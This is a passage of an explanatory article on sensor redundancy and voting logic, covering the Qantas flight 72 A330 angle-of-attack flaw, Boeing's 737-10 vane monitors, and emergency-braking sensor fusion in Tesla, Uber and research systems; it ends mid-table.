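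*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) on an A330 accident, describes how the aircraft's computers originally handled angle of attack. They compared the values from three units. If all three were valid and consistent, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2, and unit 3 served only as a check. If unit 1 or unit 2 deviated significantly from the other two, the computers stopped using the live readings and for 1.2 seconds used a remembered value, which FlightGlobal describes as the most recent valid one.

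The design compared readings from three sources to determine whether any was suspect. A timer set how long the computers would treat a reading as suspect, so the design was not a plain majority vote.

The remembered value dealt well with a single brief error that ended within 1.2 seconds. But according to FlightGlobal's account of the ATSB's findings, the computers treated a spike that arrived after the memory had expired as valid data and included it in the average. For example, if the true angle were 2 degrees and unit 1 showed 42, the average would be 22, high enough to look like an approaching stall. Mid-value selection among the three units would give 2, whenever the spike arrived.

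### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending intermittent wrong values, or spikes, on all its flight parameters. The autopilot soon disconnected, and the crew began to receive warning and caution messages, most of them spurious. Units 2 and 3 worked normally for the whole flight.

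Two minutes later, at 12:42:27, the aircraft pitched down. Angle-of-attack spikes from unit 1 had arrived 1.2 seconds apart and passed the check, and the computers had commanded the nose down as though the aircraft were close to a stall. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The ATSB's second interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009), gives a maximum nose-down angle of about 8.4 degrees and a height loss of 650 feet.

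The crew had returned to 37,000 feet and were dealing with the failure messages when the computers pitched the aircraft down again, at 12:45:08. This time it reached about 3.5 degrees nose-down and lost about 400 feet. At 12:49 the pilots made an urgency call and asked to divert to Learmonth, in Western Australia. At 12:54, after the cabin crew had reported serious injuries, the pilots declared a Mayday. They landed at 13:32, 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

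At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt. Twelve had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 of the 147 seated passengers whose belt use was recorded in the interim report had their belts unfastened. Another 23 people were out of their seats. People who were not strapped in were injured much more often and more severely.

In a full cabin, a false command of under two seconds was enough to injure more than a third of the people on board. Loss of control had little to do with the harm. The crew had the aircraft back at its cruising height within minutes, nobody died, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to a worse outcome.

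### A unit that reported only half of its fault

Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor intermittently labelled the value of one measurement as another. Other systems received the mislabelled values as valid data, and the crew got no fault message. The Amsterdam altimeter also produced erroneous data that other systems treated as valid.

Unit 1 had reported a fault in its inertial part, however, and had marked the inertial data invalid. The flight control computers went on using the angle of attack from the same unit. Until new software arrived, protection against a repeat depended on pilots responding to the inertial fault. According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus issued a bulletin eight days after the accident that told crews who saw this fault to switch off the air data part of that unit as well. Airbus revised the procedure in December, for cases in which the "off" lights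 failed to come on, and again in January 2009, after another Qantas A330 had the same fault on 27 December.

Investigators never found what triggered the unit's fault. They took the unit apart, tested its modules separately, shook it, and subjected it to rapid temperature changes. In May 2009 they flew the accident aircraft, with different units installed, for nearly 11 hours, including about two hours near a naval radio station that some might have suspected of causing interference. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip remained a possible trigger, but the ATSB had too little evidence to conclude that this had happened.

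The fault is known to have occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. One of the others, in September 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. Neither of the other two flights pitched down, which fits the ATSB's judgement that the check was generally very effective.

### Why reviews and tests missed the flaw

Airbus developed the A330/A340 flight control system in 1991 and 1992. Peer reviews, a formal safety assessment, simulation and testing did not expose the problem. The ATSB concluded that the development process had not fully considered the possible effects of frequent spikes from one unit. Nobody had seen a unit fail in this way, and the unit manufacturer's safety analysis had not identified the possibility.

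The flaw was also hard to find by testing. The check would have handled a single false reading correctly, however large. To expose the fault, testers had to send a second spike at the right interval after the first, and they had little reason to try that unless they already suspected the timer.

According to the accident summary *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, Airbus unintentionally introduced the weakness when it redesigned the first version of the algorithm to fix a problem found in flight tests before the aircraft was certified.

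The ATSB classed the pitch-down as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the two types, or about 0.00000004 per flight hour, which is within the range that certification rules allow for a hazardous effect. This rate is a rough estimate because it is based on a single event, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

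On balance, the record favours three sources. Two of the three units gave correct readings throughout, so the computers had the information they needed to ignore the third. The fault lay in the rule that combined the readings, and Airbus could correct that in software without adding a sensor. On the original 737 MAX, by contrast, MCAS did not use the second vane.

### What the new algorithm does

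The revised software still uses the average of units 1 and 2, but it no longer has the 1.2-second memory. It also checks whether the three angle-of-attack values are consistent. In addition, it monitors each value over time for inconsistency or oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, so the computers do not resume using a faulty unit between spikes.

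Rejecting a unit has a second benefit for the crew, because the warning system no longer issues false stall warnings based on its data.

Boeing and Airbus both chose to make the response to a fault last until landing. If the 737 MAX's two vanes keep disagreeing, the aircraft switches off MCAS. The A330 switches off only one unit and keeps its protection, with two units left to compare.

Airbus finished installing an interim version, which covered five parameters including angle of attack, on Qantas's A330s in November 2009. During 2011 EASA certified the later software standards for all but one of the A330 and A340 models, and it expected to certify the last in February 2012. The unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, also committed to changing the self-test to make it more likely to detect the fault, but could not remove the cause because nobody had identified it.

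### Calculating a third value

Instead of adding a third vane, designers can use software as the third source, estimating the angle of attack from measurements the aircraft already makes. There are two standard ways to do this.

One way to estimate the angle of attack is to subtract the climb angle from the pitch angle. The pitch angle is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the horizon, and the climb angle is the angle between its path and the horizon. This estimate assumes still air and level wings, and ignores the small fixed angle between wing and fuselage. The sine of the climb angle is the vertical speed divided by the airspeed.

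Suppose an aircraft has its nose 8 degrees up and is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute (40 feet per second) at a true airspeed of 250 knots (about 422 feet per second). Its climb angle is about 5.4 degrees, so its angle of attack is about 2.6 degrees, and a vane that shows 20 degrees must be wrong.

The other method calculates the angle of attack from lift. In steady flight the wings must support the aircraft's weight, and well below the stall their lift rises almost in proportion to the angle of attack, measured from the angle at which they produce none. Lift also rises with the square of the airspeed. An aircraft that needs 4 degrees above its zero-lift angle at 250 knots therefore needs about 6.25 at 200 knots, since (250/200)² is about 1.56. A computer can work out the angle from the weight, airspeed, flap setting and measured acceleration.

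Both estimates have weaknesses that a vane does not. If the aircraft in the first example flies into air rising at 20 feet per second, its true angle of attack increases at once from 2.6 degrees to about 5.3. The geometric estimate stays at 2.6 because the nose angle and climb rate have not yet changed. The lift method needs an accurate aircraft weight, and it becomes unreliable near the stall, where lift stops rising in proportion to angle of attack and accuracy matters most for a protection system.

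The check can also be circular. Nate Bement, an avionics engineering manager at Boeing, explains in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that a faulty vane can lead to bad airspeed and altitude data. An estimate that uses the same side's airspeed would inherit some of the error it was meant to catch. The effect can be small, since in the example above an airspeed reading 5 per cent too low would change the result by about 0.3 degrees.

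An estimate that is wrong by 2 or 3 degrees is a poor basis for activating a protection at a precise angle, but it can still show which of two vanes is faulty, because it only has to be closer to the good one. Shortly after lift-off on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left vane read 74.5 degrees and the right 15.3, so any estimate below about 45 would have identified the left one as faulty. If the vanes are only 6 degrees apart, just over the limit at which the 737 MAX switches off MCAS, the estimate has to be within 3 degrees of the true angle, and the updraft alone would account for most of that margin. A calculated source is therefore much more useful for detecting gross failures than small errors.

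### What EASA asked for and what Boeing built

In its 2021 review, EASA observed that each new generation of the 737 had made its systems more dependent on angle-of-attack data, but the aircraft still had two vanes, each feeding a separate computer. The design relied heavily on the crew to manage the failure of either vane. EASA did not regard the existing aircraft as unsafe, so it let the 737 MAX fly while Boeing developed a third source of angle-of-attack data.

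Descriptions of the finished system differ. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up* (2022) described a synthetic sensor that derives an angle of attack from five aircraft parameters and constantly compares it with both vanes. That would be a third source. Boeing's 2026 account instead describes five software "monitors" that test whether each vane behaves as it should at particular moments, and it mentions no third angle calculated throughout the flight. Boeing's account is probably the better guide, because it is later, more detailed and comes from the engineers themselves.

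Boeing gives three examples. A vane should swing briefly to a high value as the aircraft pitches up at take-off, so one that stays still is suspect. The vanes should read near zero once the aircraft has built up enough speed, so one that stays high is suspect. A bird strike can swing a vane to a very high value and cut the current to its anti-ice heater. A high angle can be real and a heater can fail by itself, but the combination points to a damaged vane.

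If a vane fails one of these tests, the software either blocks its data or substitutes a default value, so the error does not corrupt other calculations. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that names the left or right vane. If a fault gets past the monitors, they can silence the stick shaker with a switch. This makes it unnecessary to pull a circuit breaker for that purpose, which EASA and the FAA had disagreed over.

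On this description, the 737-10 still has two vanes and does not take a majority vote. It uses plausibility checks to identify a bad vane, which is one of the jobs a third vane would do. Boeing's account does not make clear what MCAS does next. If the flight control computers treat a rejected vane like one with an electrical fault, MCAS will continue on the other vane alone. The monitors would still check that vane, but there would be no second reading to compare with its own.

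Boeing's test pilots introduced simulated failures in flight, and the monitors caught them. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the generation before it for angle-of-attack sensor failures, and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one they found. This is good evidence about known kinds of failure, but it comes from the manufacturer, and Boeing does not report how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane on the other flights. The evidence also cannot cover failures that no 737 has yet had, and the Qantas unit failed in a way that its maker had not foreseen.

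### Certification and retrofit

In 2021, Boeing planned to certify the 737-10 in 2023. The enhanced angle-of-attack system began flight tests in March 2022, and the aircraft made its last planned certification flight in July 2026, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026, nearly six years after EASA let the 737 MAX return to service on the basis of Boeing's commitment. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) lists the enhanced angle-of-attack change among the improvements that the FAA required before certification.

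The FAA's approval started two deadlines for the rest of the 737 MAX family, set by a US law of December 2022. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* explains that Congress let Boeing certify the 737-7 and 737-10 without a modern crew-alerting system, and in return required the angle-of-attack upgrade and the stick-shaker switch on every 737 MAX, at Boeing's expense.

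In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA set out how it would apply the law. Starting one year after the 737-10's approval, the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any 737 MAX whose design lacks the enhancements. Starting three years after the approval, nobody may operate a 737 MAX without them. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives these dates as October 2027 and October 2029. An older US-registered 737 MAX could therefore fly without the new monitors until almost 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

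Outside the United States, approval of the 737-10 was still under way in late 2026. Boeing was aiming for Canadian and European certification within "months" (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"*). In early December, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that Transport Canada expected to sign off within weeks, which would clear the first delivery, to the Canadian airline WestJet.

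### What a third source costs

A third vane on the 737 would need its own heater and wiring, and probably its own air data unit, since two vanes sharing a unit would both be affected by its faults. These parts would add weight to every flight. Engineers would also have to send the new reading to systems designed for only two vanes, one on each side. Boeing avoided most but not all of this by using software. In *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2025), the FAA told airlines to expect instructions for installing new hardware, including a cockpit panel, and to assess how the changes would affect their flight and maintenance procedures.

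If each unit fails at the same rate, an aircraft with three will also have 50% more failures than one with two, and mechanics must find and repair each one. An unnoticed fault in the third unit leaves the system with only two working sources, so the spare has to be tested as carefully as the units in regular use.

The most serious drawback of a third source is that it requires more complex logic. With two readings, the software only has to decide whether they agree, but with three it must also decide which to reject, for how long, and what to do with the remaining two. A mistake in one of those decisions injured the Qantas passengers. The 737-10's monitors carry a similar risk, because each could reject a healthy vane. If the other vane were faulty at the time but still passed its tests, the aircraft would be left with only the bad reading, which is worse than an unresolved disagreement.

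In response, the ATSB called for more research rather than simpler systems. The research would examine how design engineers and safety analysts evaluate complex designs, and whether better tools, training and guidance would help them make fewer mistakes.

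## The case for braking on one credible sensor

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Airbus had three units to compare, but a car typically has only a radar and a camera facing forward. Boeing could let MCAS switch itself off because pilots can fly without it, but when something blocks the road, there may be only a second or two in which braking still helps. If AEB misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, whereas phantom braking, in which the car brakes for nothing and lets go a moment later, usually gives the people inside a jolt. The argument is therefore that a car should brake as soon as one sensor gives credible evidence of an obstacle, because waiting for a second sensor to agree is the greater risk.

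A detection would count as credible only if it lasted over several radar or camera measurements and showed an object in the car's path with a believable size and speed. The system can check all of this with one sensor's data, without waiting for the other sensor.

The claim that false braking does little harm depends on how long the braking lasts. Suppose a car at 60 km/h brakes at 0.9 g, close to the most a car can manage on a dry road, and releases after 0.3 seconds. It slows to about 50 km/h. A driver following one second (17 metres) behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, gets about 4 metres closer. If the car brakes to a standstill instead, the same driver hits it, because avoiding a collision would take a gap of about 25 metres.

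### What a short wait costs

A car's braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) and 0.9 g (8.83 metres per second squared), that is 15.7 metres. A system that starts braking 15.7 metres from an obstacle stops just short of it. If it first waits 0.3 seconds for another sensor to confirm the obstacle, the car covers 5 metres at full speed and hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

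A car that brakes t seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time hits at a speed of √(2avt), where a is the deceleration and v is the speed before braking. The table gives impact speeds in km/h for a deceleration of 0.9 g.

| Wait | From 30 km/h | From 60 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 14 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.3 seconds | 24 | 34 | 44 |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 | 44 | 56 |
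| 1 second | 30 | 60 | 80 |

If the impact speed equals the original speed, the car has reached the obstacle before starting to brake. Because of the square root in the impact-speed formula, the first tenth of a second of delay raises the impact speed the most.

These figures assume that the system has no time to confirm a detection before braking. A car travelling at 60 km/h that detects a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead has about two seconds to confirm the detection before it must brake to stop in time. The argument for braking on one sensor is therefore strongest for obstacles that appear late, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

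### What radar and cameras measure

A car's radar measures distance as a radio altimeter does, by timing a returning signal, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 review, reports that radar has a range of up to 200 metres and works well in most weather. Radar's weaknesses are low resolution and many false positives. A camera has high resolution and can recognise objects, but recognition takes a lot of computing, and the camera depends on light.

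Cameras and radar therefore tend to miss different things. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* that a camera can fail badly in the dark while radar still works, and that radar can miss small moving objects that a camera picks up.

A rule that requires both sensors to detect an obstacle before the car brakes misses every obstacle that either sensor misses. Suppose that at night the radar misses 10 obstacles in 1,000 and the camera misses 200, independently. The both-sensor rule then misses 208 in 1,000, while a rule that brakes on either sensor misses 2. But under the either-sensor rule, each false radar detection that passes the plausibility checks makes the car brake.

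### How a car combines the two

Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors into one estimate. In the simplest common form, each sensor produces its own list of objects, with positions and speeds. The software then matches the lists, for example by calculating where a radar detection should appear in the camera image. It follows each object over several measurements, which removes many brief false echoes. Finally, it applies a rule to determine which objects are likely enough to be real to justify braking.

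In Tesla's early cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) needed agreement from both the radar and the camera. On 7 May 2016, a Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver of the Model S died. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the AEB neither warned the driver nor braked.

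An either-sensor rule would probably not have saved him. The camera's software had learned to recognise vehicles from images of their rears, but the camera faced the side of a trailer. Tesla's supplier had built the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA explained that manufacturers made their object recognition selective to avoid false braking, and it found no defect. None of the dozen manufacturers it asked had designed AEB to brake for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. A filter inside each sensor can thus reject a real obstacle before any voting begins.

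There is better evidence against a second-sensor requirement in simulations of openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Zhong and colleagues set out its default rule at the time:

1. If the car is moving very slowly and the radar detects a vehicle close ahead, use the radar alone.
2. Otherwise, check whether the camera is more than 50 per cent confident that there is a vehicle ahead. If it is not, treat the road as clear, whatever the radar shows.
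3. If it is, use the matching radar detection, or the camera's own estimate if no radar detection matches.

The camera could therefore trigger braking by itself, but above walking pace or so the radar could not.

The researchers built a program that searched for simulated traffic situations ending in a crash. It reran each crash with an ideal rule that always chose the sensor closest to the truth, and if the car no longer crashed, it attributed the crash to the fusion rule. It found more than 150 such crashes across openpilot's rule and one other. In one, a cyclist cut in front of the car. The radar put the cyclist 3.9 metres ahead, when the true distance was 2.9, but the camera's confidence was only 13.5 per cent, so the car did not slow down. In another, a crashed car blocked the lane. The radar located it correctly, but the camera's confidence was 49.9 per cent.

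Giving the radar priority doesn't work either. If the software follows the nearest radar detection, the car may never overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane. Zhong and colleagues tried a rule that combined both sensors' estimates and also tracked vehicles drifting towards the car's lane. Switching to it for the last 2.5 seconds before each crash avoided 110 of the 130 distinct crashes they had found with openpilot's rule. However, those crashes came from a program that searched specifically for them, and the researchers did not count how often the new rule would brake unnecessarily.

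### Why stopped vehicles are hard for radar

When a car travels at 60 km/h, every fixed object ahead approaches it at 60 km/h, including guardrails, signs and parked cars as well as a truck stopped in the lane. Low radar resolution makes these objects hard to separate. A radar that cannot distinguish objects less than 4 degrees apart cannot separate two objects side by side within 7 metres of each other, about two lanes, at a range of 100 metres. A system that braked for every echo from a fixed object would brake constantly.

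Designers have therefore often discounted radar detections of stationary objects. The second fusion method that Zhong and colleagues tested, from the software company MathWorks, discards such detections if the object is outside the car's lane. It uses the camera to locate the lane, so a camera error can make it discard a correct radar detection.

*Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary of its investigation, describes a crash in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018. A 2014 Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in a carpool lane where a fire truck stood diagonally across the road. The vehicle in front moved into the next lane. According to the Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019), the Tesla, with Autopilot on, then accelerated and hit the truck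 at about 31 mph (50 km/h). It warned the driver 0.49 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not engage.

Westside Today's *National Transportation Safety Board releases on about 2018 crash* quotes the NTSB as calling stationary objects a "challenging scenario" for such systems. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the trade publication Carrier Management that one of the hardest cases is the "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

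When the warning came, the truck was only about 7 metres away, and a full stop from 31 mph takes about 11 metres. Braking hard at that moment would still have left an impact at about 19 mph. To stop in time, the car needed to brake earlier, in the several seconds after the vehicle ahead moved over. A one-sensor rule could have triggered that braking only if one sensor had already identified the truck as an obstacle, and the public accounts of the crash do not show that either sensor had.

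### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system that used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's own records.

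| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | System's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane |
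| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors reported no faults, and two of them had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

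The software classed a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for changing the braking force faster than a set rate. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this "action suppression" because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

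If the danger remained after that second and hard braking would prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed. If hard braking would not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold. Full braking then might have avoided the collision and would have made it much slower. But the software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching even 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits without the one-second wait would have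 cut the impact speed only from the recorded 39 mph to about 35. The limits on braking and the discarded positions therefore mattered more than the wait.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Like Boeing with the radio altimeters, Uber relied on a person as the other channel.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own AEB, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10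 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse. It also counted the woman as detected only at 50 metres, once she was fully within both the radar's range and the camera's view. The Tempe crash is therefore strong evidence against suppressing a brake command to avoid false alarms, but weaker evidence against requiring two sensors to agree.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent the collision. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking available while its own system was driving.

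### Braking lightly on one sensor and fully on two

As a compromise, a designer could let one sensor trigger a warning or light braking, and reserve full braking for when both sensors agree. Automatic emergency braking already works in stages. NHTSA lists a warning, extra braking force if the driver brakes too weakly, and automatic braking if the driver does nothing.

In the earlier example, a car at 60 km/h that waits 0.3 seconds past the last moment for full braking hits the obstacle at 34 km/h. If it brakes at 0.3 g during the wait, it hits at 27 km/h. This is a modest gain, since full braking on one sensor would have avoided the impact altogether. Light braking helps much more when it starts earlier. If one sensor detects the obstacle a second before the last moment for full braking, a second of light braking slows the car to 49 km/h and gives the other sensor nearly half a second more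 to confirm. If the detection was false, the car has lost only 11 km/h, and the driver behind has had to react to much gentler braking.

A simulation in *Study on Performance Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Emergency Braking System* (2025) shows the effect of warning and braking early. It ran a staged AEB with three sensor set-ups that differed in the number, type, range and field of view of their sensors. The best set-up gave its warning 2.25 seconds into the run and braked partially for 2 seconds before braking fully. The other two gave their warnings at 2.65 and 3.05 seconds, braked partially for only 1.1 and 0.5 seconds, and hit the obstacle. The study did not vary how many sensors had to agree.

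If radar produces many false detections, a car with staged braking will annoy its driver by braking lightly for each one, and the driver may turn the system off. Tesla's 2016 system let drivers do this from a dashboard menu, although it came back on when they next started the car.

### Two tests from 2026

A direct test would run the same car through the same situations under two rules, one that brakes when either sensor detects a hazard and one that brakes only when both do. Two studies from 2026 come close, but each tested only one design.

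Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, fitted a golf cart with a radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal. Once the radar has detected an object in three consecutive updates, the software examines the small part of the camera image where the object should be. It counts the object as confirmed by the camera if at least 2.5 per cent of the pixels there lie on an edge, such as an outline.

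The first author labelled 317 of these image patches by hand, and 159 contained an obstacle. Radar alone would have accepted all 317, since each patch came from a radar detection. Raising the edge threshold makes the camera less likely to confirm a detection, so the results show the effect of a stricter second sensor.

| Edge threshold | Obstacles missed (of 159) | False detections accepted (of 158) |
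|---|---|---|
| None (radar alone) | 0 | 158 |
| 2.5 per cent | 1 | 80 |
| 8 per cent | 29 | 24 |

At the lenient setting, the camera removed about half of the false detections and missed almost no real obstacles. At the strict setting, it removed 85 per cent of the false detections but also rejected 18 per cent of the real obstacles. The researchers chose the patches to cover a range of edge densities, so these rates do not represent ordinary driving. After dark, street lights and reflections created extra edges, and at the lenient setting only 27 per cent of the objects the camera confirmed were real.

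On the test track, the cart braked in all 33 staged threats, which is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9 per cent. It also braked in all three runs without a threat, in which objects stood near the cart's path but outside it. Akula and colleagues expect a stricter edge threshold to reduce the false stops, but this seems doubtful for those three runs, because the objects were real and had edges. A better estimate of the cart's path would probably help more.

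*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup emergency brake monitor for an automated car. The monitor calculates the exact strip of road that the car's body will sweep through and ignores everything outside it. It then checks whether something occupies the strip and whether a predicted collision leaves almost no time to brake. Conclusive evidence of either can trigger braking, generally after two or three consecutive scans at ten scans per second.

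When neither the occupied strip nor the urgency is conclusive, the monitor combines them. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and the combined score is 1 − (1 − g)(1 − t), where g is the score for the occupied strip and t is the score for urgency. Two scores of 0.7, each below the braking threshold of 0.89, give a combined score of 0.91, which is above it.

The researchers simulated 200,000 encounters with a braking vehicle ahead and 200,000 with a small target, such as a pedestrian, crossing the road, all at speeds of up to 30 km/h. The monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with the vehicle ahead, but it failed to brake in 24.2 per cent of avoidable collisions with crossing targets. It also braked falsely in 1.12 per cent of the crossings that posed no danger. Both kinds of evidence come from a single lidar, so a fault in that lidar could corrupt both, and the results do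 not show what a second sensor would add.

Even an either-evidence rule can therefore miss many sudden crossings if it requires the evidence to persist. In the crossing runs, the brake command came on average 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the target. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres in that time, but it needs more than 4 metres to stop at the braking force used in the simulation. Pan and colleagues accept these misses to keep false stops rare, because they expect the main driving system to handle most crossings first. In an ordinary car, only the driver can brake if the AEB does not.

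## The case for relying on one type of sensor: Tesla and the radar dispute

An automatic braking system with a radar and a camera needs a rule for when they disagree. Since 2021 Tesla has avoided the problem by giving up the radar. On 10 April that year Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered, as quoted by InsideEVs, that vision was much more precise, so Tesla should concentrate on it and drop sensor fusion.

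### What Tesla removed

In May 2021 Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, and called the new camera-based system Tesla Vision. It started with these two models because it sold more of them than of its others. Electrek reported that some driver-assistance features would be limited at first, and GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* says Tesla promised to restore them through software updates. Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar, but Electrek (2025) says he overruled them.

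Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in 2022 and began to drop ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, the same year. Some cars still carried non-working radar parts. Tesla's *2021+ Model X Service Manual* lists the radar's heater as non-functional since the introduction of Tesla Vision. Tesla's robotaxi service, launched in Austin in 2025, also uses only cameras (Electrek, 2026).

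Safety raters reacted at once. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from Model 3 and Model Y cars built after 27 April. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to remove its top award, and NHTSA stopped crediting the two models with automatic emergency braking and three other features. The raters acted because Tesla had changed the equipment, so their decisions are not evidence that the cameras performed worse.

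### The argument against a weaker sensor

Musk also wrote that day that cameras deliver far more data per second than radar, so radar is worth the complexity of integrating it only if it meaningfully improves the signal-to-noise ratio. Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot* reproduced his comment.

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, went further at a computer vision conference that June. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports his claim that Tesla's vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". He also argued that people judge distance and speed by sight when they drive, and that Tesla's neural networks (programs that learn from labelled examples) could learn to do the same from video.

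Karpathy showed cases in which the older system, which used radar, made mistakes and the camera-only system did not. *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers* (McLellan, 2021) describes one involving a bridge and another involving a parked truck. If a radar has poor vertical resolution, the echo from a bridge can look like an obstacle in the lane. From a radar half a metre above the road, the underside of a bridge 5 metres up and 100 metres away is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal. In a third case, the car ahead braked hard and the radar lost and re-detected it several times, which made the Tesla brake unevenly. McLellan reasonably cautions that Karpathy was unlikely to show examples in which the radar did better.

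A company that drops radar also no longer has to develop radar software or the software that combines radar and camera data. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes another advantage, which is that cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit them to every car it sells and collect training video from all of them.

Musk widened the claim in August 2025, in a post that Stocktwits quoted. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," he wrote, meaning that disagreement between sensors creates ambiguity, which raises the risk. He said this was why the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, could not drive on highways.

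### When a second sensor makes an estimate worse

Simple statistics can test the idea that a weak sensor does harm. Suppose that a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead. Their errors are independent, as likely to be high as low, and typically of size a for the camera and b for the radar. The best combination weights each reading by one divided by the square of its typical error. The typical error of the combined estimate is ab/√(a² + b²), which is always smaller than both a and b.

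For the sake of argument, the table uses Tesla's premise that the radar is the much weaker sensor on a clear day. The errors are in metres and are invented for illustration.

| Conditions | Camera alone | Radar alone | Simple average | Best weights for a clear day | Best weights for the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fog | 20 | 5 | 10.3 | 19.2 | 4.9 |

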